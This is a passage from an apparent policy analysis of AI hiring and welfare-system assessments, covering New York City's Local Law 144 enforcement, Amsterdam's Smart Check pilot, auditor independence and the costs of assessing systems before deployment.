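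In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The staff also called the city's hotline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the right department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

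The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had the resources only to respond to complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it refused to study why it gets so few complaints or to set up a way of finding violations that nobody has complained about, even though applicants are unlikely to complain if they never learn that software ranked them.

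#### What the audits can miss

An audit can follow the city's guidance and still miss a disparity. The guidance describes vendors giving an auditor combined data from several employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the guidance doesn't distinguish the ratio for all jobs together from the ratio for each job.

| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
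|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 120 of 200 (60%) | 135 of 300 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Office | 60 of 300 (20%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 180 of 500 (36%) | 165 of 500 (33%) | 0.92 |

Women do worse in both jobs, but the combined ratio looks much better because more of them applied for the job that was easier to get.

The rules also leave open whether the auditor should examine the software alone or the whole hiring decision, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes. An annual audit can also go out of date. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) found that the fairness of hiring results changed over time at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency that uses an outside company's software to find and shortlist candidates.

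An alarming assessment result does not necessarily change what is deployed. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that the law does not require employers to correct a disparity found in an audit. They do have to publish the result, which gives them a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to them.

Selective publication makes audit results difficult to interpret. *Applied and Filtered* cites research finding that 96% of published audits reported passing ratios. Most of the software may be fair, but the same figure could appear even if more than half of it failed. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and only 48 pass. If all 48 publish and only two of the other 52 do, 96% of the published audits will be passes.

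New York requires employers to publish some information, but safety cases in England's health service can stay private. A researcher measuring compliance there would have to ask manufacturers and hospitals for them.

### The pilot that ended Smart Check

Smart Check, Amsterdam's model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, is a much clearer case of an assessment stopping a deployment. After the team reweighted the training data, the model passed the offline bias test comparing Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. If the city had needed only a passing bias audit on nationality, it could have ended the assessment at that point.

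The city ran the pilot, which showed a bias against women, although the first offline test had shown one against men. The reweighting may have caused the reversal, or the new applicants may have differed from the old ones. Either way, the city couldn't have relied on the first test to predict which sex the model would treat worse.

The city had set out to build a fair model, and it dropped the project because the pilot gave good evidence that the model was unfair. Stopping was probably easier than it would have been after a full launch, because the city did not yet depend on the model. The EU AI Act was not the reason for the decision, since its duties for high-risk systems had not started to apply.

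Smart Check is only one city's project, and a project that ends publicly is easier to study than one that quietly goes ahead after a bad pilot. Still, it shows that an assessment can change a decision when the people running it measure the right outcome and the people receiving the result are willing to stop the project.

### Why assessments fail, and possible remedies

#### Organisations that classify themselves

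Most of these rules let an organisation decide whether its own system is covered, and the organisation has less work to do if it decides the system isn't. An outsider could check a sample of the systems the organisation excluded. The Agriculture Department's inspectors did something similar when they chose eight AI uses based on descriptions of those uses instead of trusting the department's labels.

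A sample drawn from an inventory can't include a system that is missing from it, though. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that the IRS had left out several AI tools that officials said were meant to help build criminal cases. The Agriculture Department relies on the people who run each system to report it, as New York City does with its own agencies, according to City & State (2026). To address this, the department will require a checklist for every technology purchase, on which staff confirm that they have listed any AI in the product and that someone has determined its impact. The checklist should catch AI in new purchases, but not free tools that employees use without asking.

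Agencies could also publish their reasons for reclassifying a system. The health department did, which gave journalists and researchers something specific to dispute. This hasn't yet led to a visible change, as the department didn't answer FedScoop's questions.

#### Assessors paid by those they assess

In New York, the employer hires the auditor. An auditor who reports an embarrassing disparity may lose next year's contract, even if nobody says so. Other fields already had this problem. Dudley (2026) reports in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* that companies pay the assessors who check their cloud security for the US government.

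One remedy is for the regulator to choose the auditor and pay the fee from a charge on employers. Another is for someone with no client to recheck a sample of audits. The comptroller found 17 potential problems, some concerning auditors' independence, which is evidence that rechecking finds defects. This doesn't show that the auditors' fees caused the defects, since an inexperienced auditor could make the same mistakes without being paid.

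In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) propose independent certification based on what a system does in real use. They argue that buyers can't distinguish careful companies from ones that only claim to be careful, so being careful gives a company no commercial advantage. A certificate could help buyers tell them apart, but companies that can choose and pay their certifier will have a reason to look for a lenient one. The proposal draws on certification in fields such as health care and security, not on a trial with AI.

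Independent assessors also need access to data. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) lists restricted data among the obstacles that auditors often face. If the welfare office's auditor could see only the overall refusal rate, paying her from public funds wouldn't help her find the irregular earners.

#### Paperwork without the power to refuse

At the IRS, an impact assessment could be missing for months without affecting the system. Agencies can prevent this by making approval a condition of use. Under the Agriculture Department's plan, its chief AI officer or a delegate will be able to reject a purchase after reviewing the checklist. Whether this is a real power will depend partly on how often the officer uses it, so the department should publish how many purchases are rejected and how many are changed by staff to avoid rejection.

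The memorandum's deadline works in a similar way, and the withdrawals at Veterans Affairs and Labor suggest that it has some effect. But it also gives agencies a stronger reason to decide that a system isn't high-impact. Someone outside the agency needs to check the classifications. Otherwise, a stricter deadline may mainly lead agencies to reclassify more systems.

#### Thin expertise

When New York's consumer department reviewed the 32 companies, it had a workbook for investigating violations and could have consulted the city's technology office, but the comptroller found that it used neither. The comptroller's results suggest that a more thorough review of the same documents would have found much more. The city has since agreed to consult the technology office, which is cheaper than hiring specialists for every department.

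Requiring more reviews won't achieve much if the same few experts have to do them all. The IRS's policy, manual section 10.24.1, calls for independent reviews of all high-impact uses, but FedScoop reports that GAO warned the agency may lack the staff to oversee individual systems. The IRS's research division also said in July 2026 that it was still waiting for the Treasury Department's guidance on the memorandum.

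### The cost of assessing first

The case against compulsory assessments is that they cost money, delay useful systems and can leave people with worse ones in the meantime. Papakonstantinou and colleagues, who want more independent scrutiny, accept that governance has a high upfront cost and can slow deployment. IRS officials told GAO that without good AI models the agency might be less able to reduce the number of audits that lead to no change in tax. If so, holding back a better model puts more people through such audits.

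Delay is a weaker excuse for the federal agencies that missed the April deadline. The Biden administration had introduced similar requirements in March 2024, so the agencies had about two years to prepare. But the general objection is serious, and we can work out when it holds.

Return to the welfare office, where the old procedure wrongly refuses 1,000 people a year. Suppose the new model either handles irregular earnings badly, and wrongly refuses 800, or handles them well, and wrongly refuses 300. If the office discovers the flaw, it can keep irregular earners on the old procedure, which also brings the total down to 300. A proper assessment takes six months, during which the office uses the old procedure for everyone. These are the wrongful refusals over five years:

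| | Start now, never find the flaw | Start now, find the flaw after a year | Assess for six months first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has the flaw | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1,850 |
| The model has no flaw | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,850 |

If the model has no flaw, the assessment costs 350 people their benefit. If it has one that the office would otherwise never find, the assessment saves 2,150. Assessing first is therefore better whenever the chance of a flaw is more than 14%:

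350 / (4,000 − 1,500) = 0.14

If the office would find the flaw by itself within a year, the chance has to be more than 70%. The objection is therefore strong where a deployer can quickly detect and undo harm. An office that tracked refusals by group, for example, might do better to start with a small pilot. The objection is much weaker for a case like Robodebt, which ran for years despite repeated warnings.

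The office can reduce the delay without giving up the assessment. It could run the model in shadow mode while officers work as usual, or release it first for claimants with steady wages, whose records the model handles well. Offices that buy the same model could share the cost of testing it and pay separately only for studying their own staff and claimants.

All these savings depend on the office acting on what it learns. If it spends six months on an assessment, finds the flaw and launches the model for everyone anyway, it will wrongly refuse 4,100 people over the five years, 100 more than if it had skipped the assessment.
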